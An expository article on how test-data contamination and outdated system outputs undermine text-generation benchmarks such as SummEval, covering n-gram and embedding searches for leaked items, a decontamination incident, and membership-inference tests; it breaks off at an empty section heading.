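# Contaminated test data and outdated systems in text-generation benchmarks

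## What text-generation benchmarks measure and how they lose validity

A text-generation benchmark is a fixed set of test material for measuring how well computer programs write. The task may be to summarise a news article, translate a paragraph or give the next reply in a conversation. Because every program is tested on the same material, researchers can compare programs that different teams built years apart.

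Most programs tested today are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to write from huge collections of text, much of it from the web. Benchmarks are often on the web too, so a model's training data may include the test. Researchers call it contamination when test material, or a close variant of it, appears in what a model learned from or can look up during the test. A separate weakness of some benchmarks is that they contain machine-written texts from systems no longer in use. Either fault damages a benchmark's validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Both are easy to miss because neither is visible in the score.

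### Two kinds of benchmark

The more familiar kind of benchmark scores generation systems, the models or programs that write the text. Each test item contains a source, which is the material the system works from, such as an article to summarise, a sentence to translate or the conversation so far. Most items also contain a reference, which is a model answer usually written by a person. An evaluator then scores the system's output. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also includes the criterion, the quality being judged, because a summary can be fluent and still get the facts wrong.

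An evaluator is any automatic method of scoring text. The best-known ones are formulas that count the word sequences an output shares with a reference text, without considering meaning. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures what share of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the output.

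Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) showed in *USR* that a meaningless dialogue reply can score well on F-1, another measure of word overlap. They tested a fake system that always gave the same reply, a string of the ten most common words and punctuation marks in the data. It scored 25.6, which was 3.6 points higher than a neural network that other researchers had trained for the task.

Scoring texts against human-written references has become less valid as LLMs have become better writers. Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation* that LLM texts sometimes match or beat human ones, and that it makes little sense to mark down a text for differing from a reference that is no better. Many researchers have therefore turned to LLM judges, which are LLMs prompted to rate or compare texts. Reiter complains that many of these researchers never check whether the judge works for their purpose.

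That check needs the other kind of benchmark, the meta-evaluation benchmark, which is a set of stored system outputs with human ratings. The evaluator under test scores these stored outputs instead of new ones, and the researcher measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings.

### SummEval and Topical-Chat

SummEval is the standard example for summaries. To build it, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, drew 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories with human-written bullet-point summaries. They took summaries of each article from 16 neural systems that had come out between 2017 and 2019, which makes 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every one from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

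- coherence, whether the sentences build on one another;
- consistency, whether the facts match the article;
- fluency, whether each sentence is well formed;
- relevance, whether the summary picks out what is important.

The data are public on GitHub.

The human ratings are less reliable than a gold standard should be. Crowd workers' scores showed almost no correlation with experts' scores, so Fabbri and colleagues tested evaluators against the experts alone. Agreement among the experts was poor at first, at 0.41 where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 only after a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and reconsidered their disagreements. The experts also rated the references poorly, giving them an average of 3.26 for coherence, against 4.18 for BART, one of the newer systems in the set. Many of the references were bullet points run together, and some contained click-bait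 for other stories. Reiter's point about references already applied to this material in 2020.

The usual benchmark for dialogue is a small set of ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi collected on Topical-Chat, a corpus of conversations between people. It covers 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. People wrote two of the six, and one small neural network generated the other four, using a different setting for picking the next word each time. Three annotators judged whether each reply was understandable, natural, in keeping with the conversation, interesting and well informed, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. The two sets of human replies averaged 4.80 and 4.25 overall, and the four sets of machine replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. An evaluator can therefore do quite well on this data just by distinguishing human replies from those of a weak model. Mehri and Eskenazi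 state that they wanted replies of varying quality and were not trying to use the best system.

### Turning agreement into a number

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It compares two orderings of the same things, and runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). For a meta-evaluation benchmark, a common version is the input-level correlation, which Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, define as an average over sources. For each article, rank its summaries by their mean human rating, rank them again by the evaluator's score, and compute ρ between the two rankings. Then average the results over all n articles:

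input-level Spearman = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ) / n

When no two summaries tie, ρ for one article with m summaries is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m × (m² − 1))

Here is an invented article with four summaries.

| Summary | Mean human rating | Human rank | Evaluator's score | Evaluator's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.67 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4.00 | 2 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
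| C | 3.33 | 3 | 0.60 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2.00 | 4 | 0.35 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Suppose that on another article people's order is again A, B, C, D, while the evaluator's order is B, C, A, D. The squared differences add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. If the benchmark held only these two articles, the evaluator's input-level correlation would be 0.6.

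Only how an evaluator ranks summaries of the same article counts, so one that scores everything far too generously is not penalized if it ranks them correctly. The result also depends on which summaries are in the set, which matters a good deal once the systems are old.

A published correlation depends on what the researchers ranked. On Topical-Chat, Mehri and Eskenazi's own evaluator reached a correlation of 0.42 when they compared individual replies and 1.0 when they used the same ratings to compare the average scores of whole systems. Ranking a handful of systems whose quality differs widely is much easier than ranking replies.

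Small differences in the mean human rating may also be unreliable. Hu and colleagues asked two people to compare pairs of SummEval summaries again. When all three original annotators had scored the two summaries a full point apart, the new judgments matched the original order in 88% of cases. When the means differed only because one of the three annotators had departed from the others by a point, the new judgments matched in 42% of cases, no better than chance. An evaluator that disagrees with the original order on such a pair may therefore not be wrong.

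### What can leak

SummEval has four parts that could end up in a model's training data: the articles, the references, the 1,600 machine summaries and the human ratings. The damage to the benchmark's validity would vary greatly depending on which part leaked.

A leaked source is the mildest case. A system trained on the article has been exposed to its names and events, but not to a good summary of it. An LLM judge gains even less, since the test supplies the article anyway. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) do not count this as contamination. They reserve the word for leaks that carry some signal of the right answer, although they expect familiarity with the inputs to raise scores a little. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a training corpus collected from the web, uses the word more broadly. It distinguishes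 contamination by inputs alone from contamination by inputs with their labels (the right answers), and it considers a test set unsuitable when the labels are in the training data. The broader usage is more practical for news benchmarks, because CNN and the Daily Mail had published their articles online before anyone made a benchmark of them, so exposure of the sources is close to certain. That exposure should be recorded, but it is a poor reason on its own to discard a score.

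BLEU and ROUGE reward overlap with the reference, so a system that reproduces a memorised reference will get a near-perfect score without summarising anything, and even partial recall helps. But exposure to references does not always raise scores. GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, did worse after Palavalli and colleagues trained it on reference summaries without their articles than it did without that exposure. An LLM judge that has memorised a reference could also use it as a model answer, even if the researcher meant to withhold it.

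SummEval's stored machine summaries matter mostly when the benchmark is used to test an evaluator. Some evaluators, including BARTScore and others listed by Lan and colleagues, score a text by the probability a language model assigns it, treating higher probability as a sign of quality. A language model that has trained on SummEval's summaries will assign them higher probabilities than it otherwise would, even the bad ones, so its scores will partly reflect prior exposure. A generation system that has trained on these summaries can copy them when it summarizes the same articles. Palavalli and colleagues therefore count an alternative summary of a book as contamination even when the training data doesn't include the official reference.

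The ratings in a meta-evaluation benchmark are its answer key, and they can leak too. A judge model trained on summaries together with their scores can reproduce those scores from memory. It would then correlate very well with the ratings in SummEval but might be no better than before at judging new summaries. This problem arises only if the leaked ratings are linked to their texts, since the scores alone would reveal little more than which ones are common.

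### Copies, rewordings and the moment of exposure

Exact copies are the easiest leaks to recognise, but test data leaks in many other forms. Palavalli and colleagues describe test sets that leak in part, items scattered among unrelated documents, summaries that appear before their articles instead of after them, and items that are reworded or surrounded by extra material. Reworded items are hard to find in practice because the standard search looks for long word sequences that the test and training data share.

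Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, class exact copies, paraphrases, translations and reformatted items together as direct contamination, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure in every case. They also cite an experiment in which a modest-sized model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test items, so reworded items can be enough for a model to learn from. A German version of a CNN story and its summary shares almost no word sequences with the English original, yet it gives away nearly all of the content.

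Private test sets do not prevent every form of contamination. Angulo and colleagues describe a derivative form, in which the item stays secret but the document behind it is public, as would be the case for a benchmark of unpublished summaries of published articles. They also describe a distributional form, in which the items are new but follow a pattern the model has seen so often that it can answer without using the skill being tested. This second form should be applied carefully to summaries, because CNN/DailyMail includes a training portion that is meant to teach models its house style. Palavalli and colleagues call this prior task understanding and do not count it as contamination. That seems right, as long as nobody presents the score as the work of a model that had never seen the task.

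A model can be exposed to test data at three points. The first is pretraining, the initial pass over a vast body of web text, which may include public files such as SummEval's. The second is later training, for which companies sometimes use material from users' conversations, including those of researchers. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers that concerned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had pasted test material into the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. They had entered about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. The datasets entered almost in full included SummEval, three other sets for testing evaluators (RealSumm, NEWSROOM and OpenMEVA), and expert error annotations from a 2022 translation competition.

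This is good evidence that OpenAI received the material and could have trained on it, but not evidence that it did. Balloccu and colleagues' figures also assume that a whole dataset leaked when a paper did not mention taking a sample. Asking ChatGPT to rate SummEval's summaries does not require revealing the human ratings, although several papers in the review did include labels of some kind in their prompts.

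Contamination can also occur during the test, when a model with access to a search engine finds a public benchmark and its answers. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination and stress that it is specific to a single run. A benchmark's makers cannot rule it out in advance, and it can affect even a model with clean training data. An LLM judge with web access, for example, could find SummEval's ratings with one query.

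Researchers worried about leaked test data before ChatGPT. Mehri and Eskenazi also collected ratings on a second dialogue dataset, PersonaChat, and had four systems write replies for it. They dropped one of the four before releasing the data because of possible leakage.

### When the systems are too old

In the example of the two invented articles, the evaluator's scores would change if summary D came from a 2017 system and were dropped because no current system writes anything so poor. Without D, ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 on the first article and from 0.4 to −0.5 on the second, so the average drops from 0.6 to zero. The evaluator is the same and nothing has leaked, but all of its apparent skill came from ranking the bad summary last.

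A meta-evaluation benchmark loses validity when the systems that produced its stored outputs become outdated. People use those outputs as a sample to draw conclusions about evaluators that will go on to score other, newer outputs. Once the sample stops resembling the newer outputs, the conclusions no longer follow, even if the data is clean. A generation system is therefore outdated when its outputs differ so much from current ones that results on them no longer apply to current ones. A system's age is a warning sign, but doesn't by itself make the system outdated. Benchmarks that collect fresh output from whichever system is under test largely avoid this problem.

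One summary in SummEval contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency. Reiter describes LLM texts as almost always fluent, so an evaluator's ability to catch such repetition now matters little. SummEval's ratings are also very lopsided. Hu and colleagues found that all three experts gave a 5 for consistency to 1,306 of the 1,600 summaries, and a 5 for fluency to 1,150. On those two qualities, much of an evaluator's correlation with the expert ratings depends on how it scores a minority of faulty texts from old systems.

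Fabbri and colleagues noticed that word-overlap formulas did unexpectedly well on consistency. They suggested that the systems of the time mostly copied phrases from the article, which makes overlap a fair guide to accuracy. If so, the result reflects those systems at least as much as the formulas, and overlap should be a less reliable guide for systems that paraphrase. Relevance ratings vary more, so SummEval may remain more useful for relevance.

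SummEval was meant to address the problem of outdated systems. Until then, researchers had tested summary evaluators on ratings from two older series of competitions, DUC and TAC. By 2020 the TAC sets were six to twelve years old, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) warned that nobody knew whether conclusions from them still held. It cited Peyrard's 2019 finding that most TAC summaries were worse than those from newer systems, and that evaluators disagreed strongly about higher-quality summaries.

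Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, revisited Peyrard's experiments and found that evaluators disagree within any narrow range of quality, low or high, perhaps because similar summaries are hard to rank. This corrects the explanation for the disagreement but does little to make an old benchmark valid. If current systems write summaries of similar quality, evaluators have to rank within a narrow range, and a test set that mixes good summaries with terrible ones will overstate how well they do it. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, make the related observation that the surface features older evaluators rely on often no longer distinguish newer outputs from one another.

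Benchmarks can also lose validity through saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. They found this in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. A saturated benchmark may not show which of the top models is better, even if its scores are free of contamination and all come from current systems.

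SummEval and Topical-Chat may well suffer from both contamination and outdated systems. Hu and colleagues cite "outdated generation systems and potential data contamination" in many widely used benchmarks as a reason for building a new one, but they measure neither problem. Their experiments on the original SummEval concern the averaging of human ratings and the choice of correlation. They do not test whether any of their 16 LLM judges had memorised the benchmark or compare its summaries with those of current systems. Their replacement also reuses the old articles and conversations, so it inherits any exposure they have had. Both problems are plausible because the files are public and the systems date from 2019 or earlier, but confirming them would require searching the training data for the test material and comparing the old outputs with new ones.

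## Searching the training data for test material

Anyone with access to a model's training data can search it directly for leaked test material. Most AI companies keep their data secret, so mainly developers and outsiders studying the few models with public data can do this. The standard search looks for word sequences that appear in both the test and the training data. It takes little compute and finds verbatim copies, but finding rewordings and translations requires slower methods.

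### How the search works

The first step is to choose what to search for. The source and the reference need separate searches, because a leaked article reveals much less of the expected answer than a leaked summary of it. A meta-evaluation benchmark also needs a search for its stored outputs. The human ratings are numbers too short to search for, so the practical way to find them is to open any training document that contains several stored outputs and check it for the scores.

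A program then splits the test and training data into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. It lists every n-gram, or sequence of n consecutive tokens, in the test data. If n is 8, a 40-token reference contains 33 n-grams, starting with tokens 1 to 8 and 2 to 9 and ending with tokens 33 to 40. Ten thousand references of that length contain 330,000, and an index of them easily fits in memory. The program reads through the training data once and looks up each 8-gram in the index. When it finds a match, it compares the tokens on either side until the two texts differ, which gives the full length of the matching passage.

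Each source or reference then gets a score:

longest-match score = tokens in the longest matching passage / tokens in the whole source or reference

The last step is to set a threshold, flag the items above it and decide what to do with them. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, used this procedure to clean translation tests before an experiment on deliberate leaks. They searched for 8-grams of sub-word tokens, left capitals and punctuation unchanged, and flagged an example if the longest match covered more than 70% of its source or of its reference. Around 10% of the test examples were already in the training data. That data came from public collections, so other models trained on them may well have been exposed to the same examples.

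That overall figure combines very different rates for the two test sets. Kocyigit and colleagues removed 681 examples, about 7%, from the 2023 test set of WMT, an annual translation competition. They also removed 900 examples, about 30%, from the part of FLORES they used, which covered three languages with little text online.

The training data contained almost no text in the three FLORES languages, so most of those matches were probably English sentences without their translations. Leaking only the English sentence is much less serious than leaking the sentence pair, and distinguishing the two cases requires separate searches.

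### Near-copies, stock phrases and quotations

The table shows how a hypothetical 40-token reference would score against different training data. The last column uses an older measure, which counts every token in any matching 8-gram, wherever the match comes from.

| Training data contain | Longest match | Longest-match score | Tokens in any match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 consecutive tokens of the reference | 30 | 75% | 75% |
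| The whole reference with its 20th token changed | 20 | 50% | 97.5% |
| Three 10-token stock phrases, in unrelated documents | 10 | 25% | 75% |
| A paraphrase that shares one 9-token passage | 9 | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The 70% rule flags the first case but not the paraphrase, even though the paraphrase may reveal all of the reference's content. It also misses the near-copy, because one changed token cuts the longest match in half. The older measure flags the near-copy, but it also flags a reference that merely contains three common phrases.

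Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four such measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search. They reasoned that a good measure should flag the items on which a model does suspiciously well, so they compared each model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the unflagged items. The difference was statistically significant in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark when they used the longest match, and in 33 to 37 when they used the other three measures. The comparison cannot rule out that some flagged items were easier.

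The best thresholds for the longest match ranged from 5% to 23%, depending on the benchmark and the model. These are far below 70%, and most of them would flag all four cases in the table. They should not be copied for summaries or translations, because they come from tests of question answering, mathematics and code, and Singh and colleagues picked each one because it gave the clearest effect. Still, they suggest that 70% is too lenient for someone who wants to be sure a test set is clean. Keeping every item's score and inspecting the middle range is safer than recording only a yes or no.

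A low threshold brings more false alarms. Math word problems were especially prone to them in the study because of snippets such as "a mosaic with chips of". News summaries have a similar problem because a reference that includes a minister's 30-token statement will match every report that quoted it.

Many references and older systems' outputs copy phrases from the source article, so an article in the training data can also produce long matches even if no summary leaked. Reading the matching document helps distinguish the two cases. A leaked summary's sentences usually appear together and in order, while in the article they are scattered among others.

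The choice of n involves a similar trade-off. A small n produces more coincidental matches, and a large n misses copies edited every few words. Singh and colleagues found that searches missed important matches when n was above 8 or when they ignored passages that occur only once in the training data. Developers nevertheless tend to use longer sequences. The published rules collected in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) range from 10-grams for DeepSeek-R1 to 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5.

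Short texts need special care with any of these settings. A seven-token dialogue reply contains no 8-grams, so the search cannot flag it. A ten-token reply exceeds the 70% threshold if it contains one eight-token stock phrase.

The longest match did worse than the other measures on HellaSwag and PIQA, two benchmarks on which a model answers by assigning probabilities to the options. Singh and colleagues suspect that any phrase from the training data raises an option's probability, even if the phrase comes from an unrelated document. Evaluators that score a text by its probability, such as BARTScore, could be affected in the same way, so it makes sense to compute both measures when testing them.

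A match also does not prove that a score is inflated. The search flagged up to about half of the items in two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, but the matches had no measurable effect on any model's score.

### Finding reworded copies

To find rewordings, researchers compare meanings instead of strings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is near 1 for very similar texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. Researchers retrieve the training texts closest to each test item, then use an LLM to identify the real duplicates.

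Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for test material. The full data were too large to embed, so they embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training. Embedding this text, about 260 GB, took two days on eight high-end processors. For each test item, a Gemini model then checked up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five training datasets.

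They found "semantic duplicates", texts with equivalent content in different words, for every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. They then tested several developers' published filters and some standard alternatives on these duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods together removed 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP.

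Both stages of the search were necessary. Only 60–85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so a similarity threshold alone would have produced many false positives. Checking only the closest text would have missed most cases, because the closest text was a duplicate for just 28% of CodeForces problems.

The LLM's own errors need measuring too. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent tasks, but it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, comparing one test item with 100 unrelated candidates would produce about five false duplicates, so the researchers had a stronger model recheck every pair the first one accepted.

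Their definition of a duplicate is very broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts stated different problems that the same algorithm solves. One pair matches a question about zeros and ones in a string with the exercise of finding the largest sum of neighboring numbers. Most programmers would call working on such related problems practice, and Palavalli and colleagues exclude something similar from contamination as prior task understanding. The 100% figure for MBPP is probably due more to how common beginner exercises are than to leaks.

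Such duplicates can still raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half of the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on that half and on the half without duplicates. When they trained the model on texts that were merely close in the embedding search, accuracy was between 65% and 69%.

In a more realistic test, they mixed 500 rewritten mysteries into 10,000 training examples, four for each of 125 test items. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than after clean training, although part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean version's score fell. The effect varies by benchmark. Rewritten copies of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

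The MuSR result matters for anyone who plans to delete the flagged items and report a score on the rest, because that score can still be inflated if exposure to some items also helps with others.

The experiments covered only code and puzzles, so nobody has shown how far these findings apply to summaries or translations. Anyone searching for reworded summaries first has to decide what counts as a duplicate. A different summary of the same article should count, as alternative summaries do for Palavalli and colleagues. A summary of another newspaper's report on the same event is a weaker case and would be better recorded separately.

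### Finding translated copies

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested whether training on a translated test helps a model on the English original. They trained four small open models on English data plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items. They tested the models in English on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

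| Model | MMLU accuracy with no Arabic test items | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in exposure for all four models. Two tests for signs of memorisation in a model's English answers mostly failed to detect the exposure. But leaked answers probably don't explain all of the gains. None of the training conditions added Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the improvement could come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Gemma also started below the 25% that random guessing would give.

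Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage supplied during the test. Two models improved, one went up and down, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure. Abbas and colleagues point out that a leaked question is less useful when the passage already contains the answer. Summarisation also supplies the text, but a system could still learn from a leaked reference what to include. The study does not establish how much a translated reference would help.

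Researchers can search for translated copies by translating the test set into the main languages of the training data and repeating the n-gram search. This takes little compute, but it finds only copies whose wording is close to the new translation. A multilingual embedding model is more promising because it can place a sentence near its translation. The Olmo 3 search found some duplicates this way, including a Chinese instruction to sort a dictionary by its values. Texts in another language made up only 1.6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 1.0% of the MBPP duplicates. Such copies may be rare in Olmo 3's data, or the search may have missed many of them.

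### Removing test material before training

Developers can run all of these searches before training and delete the documents that match, which is called decontamination. If the model has already been trained, they can only remove the affected items from the test or report them separately. Removing test items makes the new score hard to compare with published ones. In SummEval, removing one article also removes its 16 summaries.

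Decontamination can miss even exact copies of test items. Olmo 3's developers filtered their data with a 13-gram search, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items word for word in the data for the model's last training stage. The developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and have since corrected the data.

Reworded test items can get past a careful team, as happened in July 2026 with Soofi S, an open German-English model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies. Its training data included QA-base, a collection of paraphrased practice questions that was supposed to draw only on the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Soon after the release, people looking through the published collection noticed paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, including its Diamond subset. The questions appeared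 in both English and machine-translated German.

The developers confirmed the finding and explained the cause in a revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). GPQA has no training portion, but Hugging Face, which hosts it, labels its single set of test questions "train" by default. The program that assembled QA-base selected data by that label. A full check found the same mistake with three more benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks), none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

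The contamination had not been visible in the scores during training. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, without a jump when the contaminated data came in. Accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 18.3 points under the same monitoring. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase of training. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise on GPQA Diamond came from the leaked questions, because the developers did not train a comparison model without them.

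The error had already affected how people described the model. Before the discovery, The Decoder's news article *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) credited the German data recipe with a 9.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model of the same design. Droste and colleagues withdrew their GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in their comparison. According to The Decoder, the ranking did not change. Project member Nicolas Flores Herr said the incident showed that openness works, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data were public.

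The developers now also check each dataset against a list of permitted portions, based on the dataset's original publication, and search the final training data for n-grams from their tests. The list would have prevented this leak, but the n-gram search might not have, because it tends to miss paraphrases and German translations. SummEval has no training portion either, so a program that relies on labels could add it to the training data in the same way.

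## Testing for contamination when the training data are secret

When a model's training data are secret, outsiders can only examine how the model behaves on the test. After training on a text, a model usually predicts it better, completes it more exactly or scores higher on it. But nobody can observe how the same model would have behaved without that exposure. Every method therefore needs a stand-in for that unobserved behaviour, such as the model's behaviour on other texts, a shuffled copy of the test or reworded items, or the behaviour of other models. Most disputes about these methods concern whether the stand-in is fair.

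### Unusually predictable text

Membership inference is the attempt to decide, from a model's behaviour, whether a given text was in its training data. A widely used method for language models is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). It requires access to token probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so a researcher can feed in an existing text and read off the probability of each token that actually follows. New text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities. Training on the text raises them, so the method looks only at the least likely k% of tokens:

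Min-K% score = sum of log p over the least likely k% of tokens / number of those tokens

Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20. At that setting, the score for a ten-token sentence is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities of its two least likely tokens. If those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the logarithms are −3.91 and −3.00, and the score is −3.45. A sentence whose two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30 scores −1.41, and is more likely to be training text because its score is higher. To classify texts, the researcher needs a threshold score, which has to be set using texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

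A sentence can also score high simply because it is easy to predict. A later variant, Min-K%++, tries to correct for this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same point. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula:

token score = (log p − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation with the same weights. The actual token has the same probability in both of these invented cases.

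| Probabilities at this point | log p of actual token | μ | σ | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual token 0.2, eight others 0.1 each | −1.61 | −2.16 | 0.28 | +2.0 |
| Actual token 0.2, one other 0.8 | −1.61 | −0.50 | 0.55 | −2.0 |

Min-K% gives the same score to any two tokens that the model assigned a probability of 0.2. Min-K%++ gives such a token a high score if 0.2 was the highest of many low probabilities, and a low score if the model strongly favoured a different token.

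Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a set they built from 394 Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and 394 written after the start of 2023. The models could not have trained on the later pages. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for a score that uses all the tokens.

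Shi and colleagues also planted 200 items from each of four benchmarks in a collection of 27 million tokens and trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on it. Min-K% distinguished the planted items from other items of the same benchmarks with an average AUC of 0.86. This test is closer to the real task, but the collection was tiny by pretraining standards. The result also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When they cut the rate to a tenth, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 0.74 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Detection was also harder with smaller models and shorter texts, so one-sentence dialogue replies are about the worst case.

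### Dates, weak signals and proof

Old and new Wikipedia pages differ in more than whether a model was trained on them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate WikiMIA's old pages from its new ones without using a language model. A rule that looked only at the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3% of the old pages while misclassifying 5% of the new ones. A classifier that used word counts identified 94.7%. The best published result for a method that queried a model was 43.2%, from Min-K%++.

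Blind classifiers also beat the best reported results on seven other test sets. The margin was narrow on one of these, which compared research papers from two consecutive months. Even so, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or a term tied to a March conference deadline. A high AUC on such data is no evidence that a method detects exposure. Some newer studies add fairer tests. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, also uses MIMIR, whose makers tried to minimize the differences between the two groups.

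Anyone testing whether a model was trained on SummEval's stored summaries would face the same problem. Summaries that a current LLM wrote last week are certainly new, but they read very differently from those of a 2017 system. Testers could make a fairer comparison by running one of the old systems, such as BART, on other articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set, provided that nobody has published those summaries. SummEval's articles are a random sample of that set, so the two groups of summaries should differ little except in whether they were published.

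Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested a range of methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. With fair comparisons, the methods barely beat guessing in most settings. Duan and colleagues say this is because the models made only a few passes over a huge collection and because the boundary between training texts and other texts is fuzzy.

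Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, replied that weak methods were part of the problem. They applied a stronger method, which requires training many comparison models, to models of up to 1 billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Outsiders could not afford to train such comparison models for a commercial LLM, and would not know what data to use.

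Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) offer a more practical reply in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, arguing that the methods work when researchers test many documents together. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose exposure raises an item's score by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, which is far too little to notice in one item. With 1,000 exposed items and 1,000 fair controls, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/1000), or 0.045 standard deviations. The effect is then 2.2 times its standard error, usually enough for statistical significance. With 100 items in each group, it is only 0.7 times its standard error. But pooling would make a small difference in style between the groups just as significant, so fair controls become even more important.

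Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, doubt that better methods or larger samples could ever prove that a model trained on a text. Proof would require a known false positive rate, which is how often the method would flag a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the text. Using newer texts as controls brings back the date problem. Controls from just after the model's training cutoff reduce this problem, but they only suit texts from just before the cutoff, and developers' stated cutoff dates are not always accurate.

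Even unpublished drafts are imperfect controls because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, publishing a text also affects what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling drew Harry Potter's name at random from a list, and that a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. SummEval has the same problem on a smaller scale. Research papers quote its summaries, so a model can predict a quoted summary well without having trained on the data file.

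Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: random markers planted before publication, statistical watermarks in the text, and long passages extracted from the model. That standard is appropriate for a lawsuit, but someone choosing a benchmark can act on weaker evidence. They should describe such evidence as grounds for suspicion and state what the controls were.

### The order test

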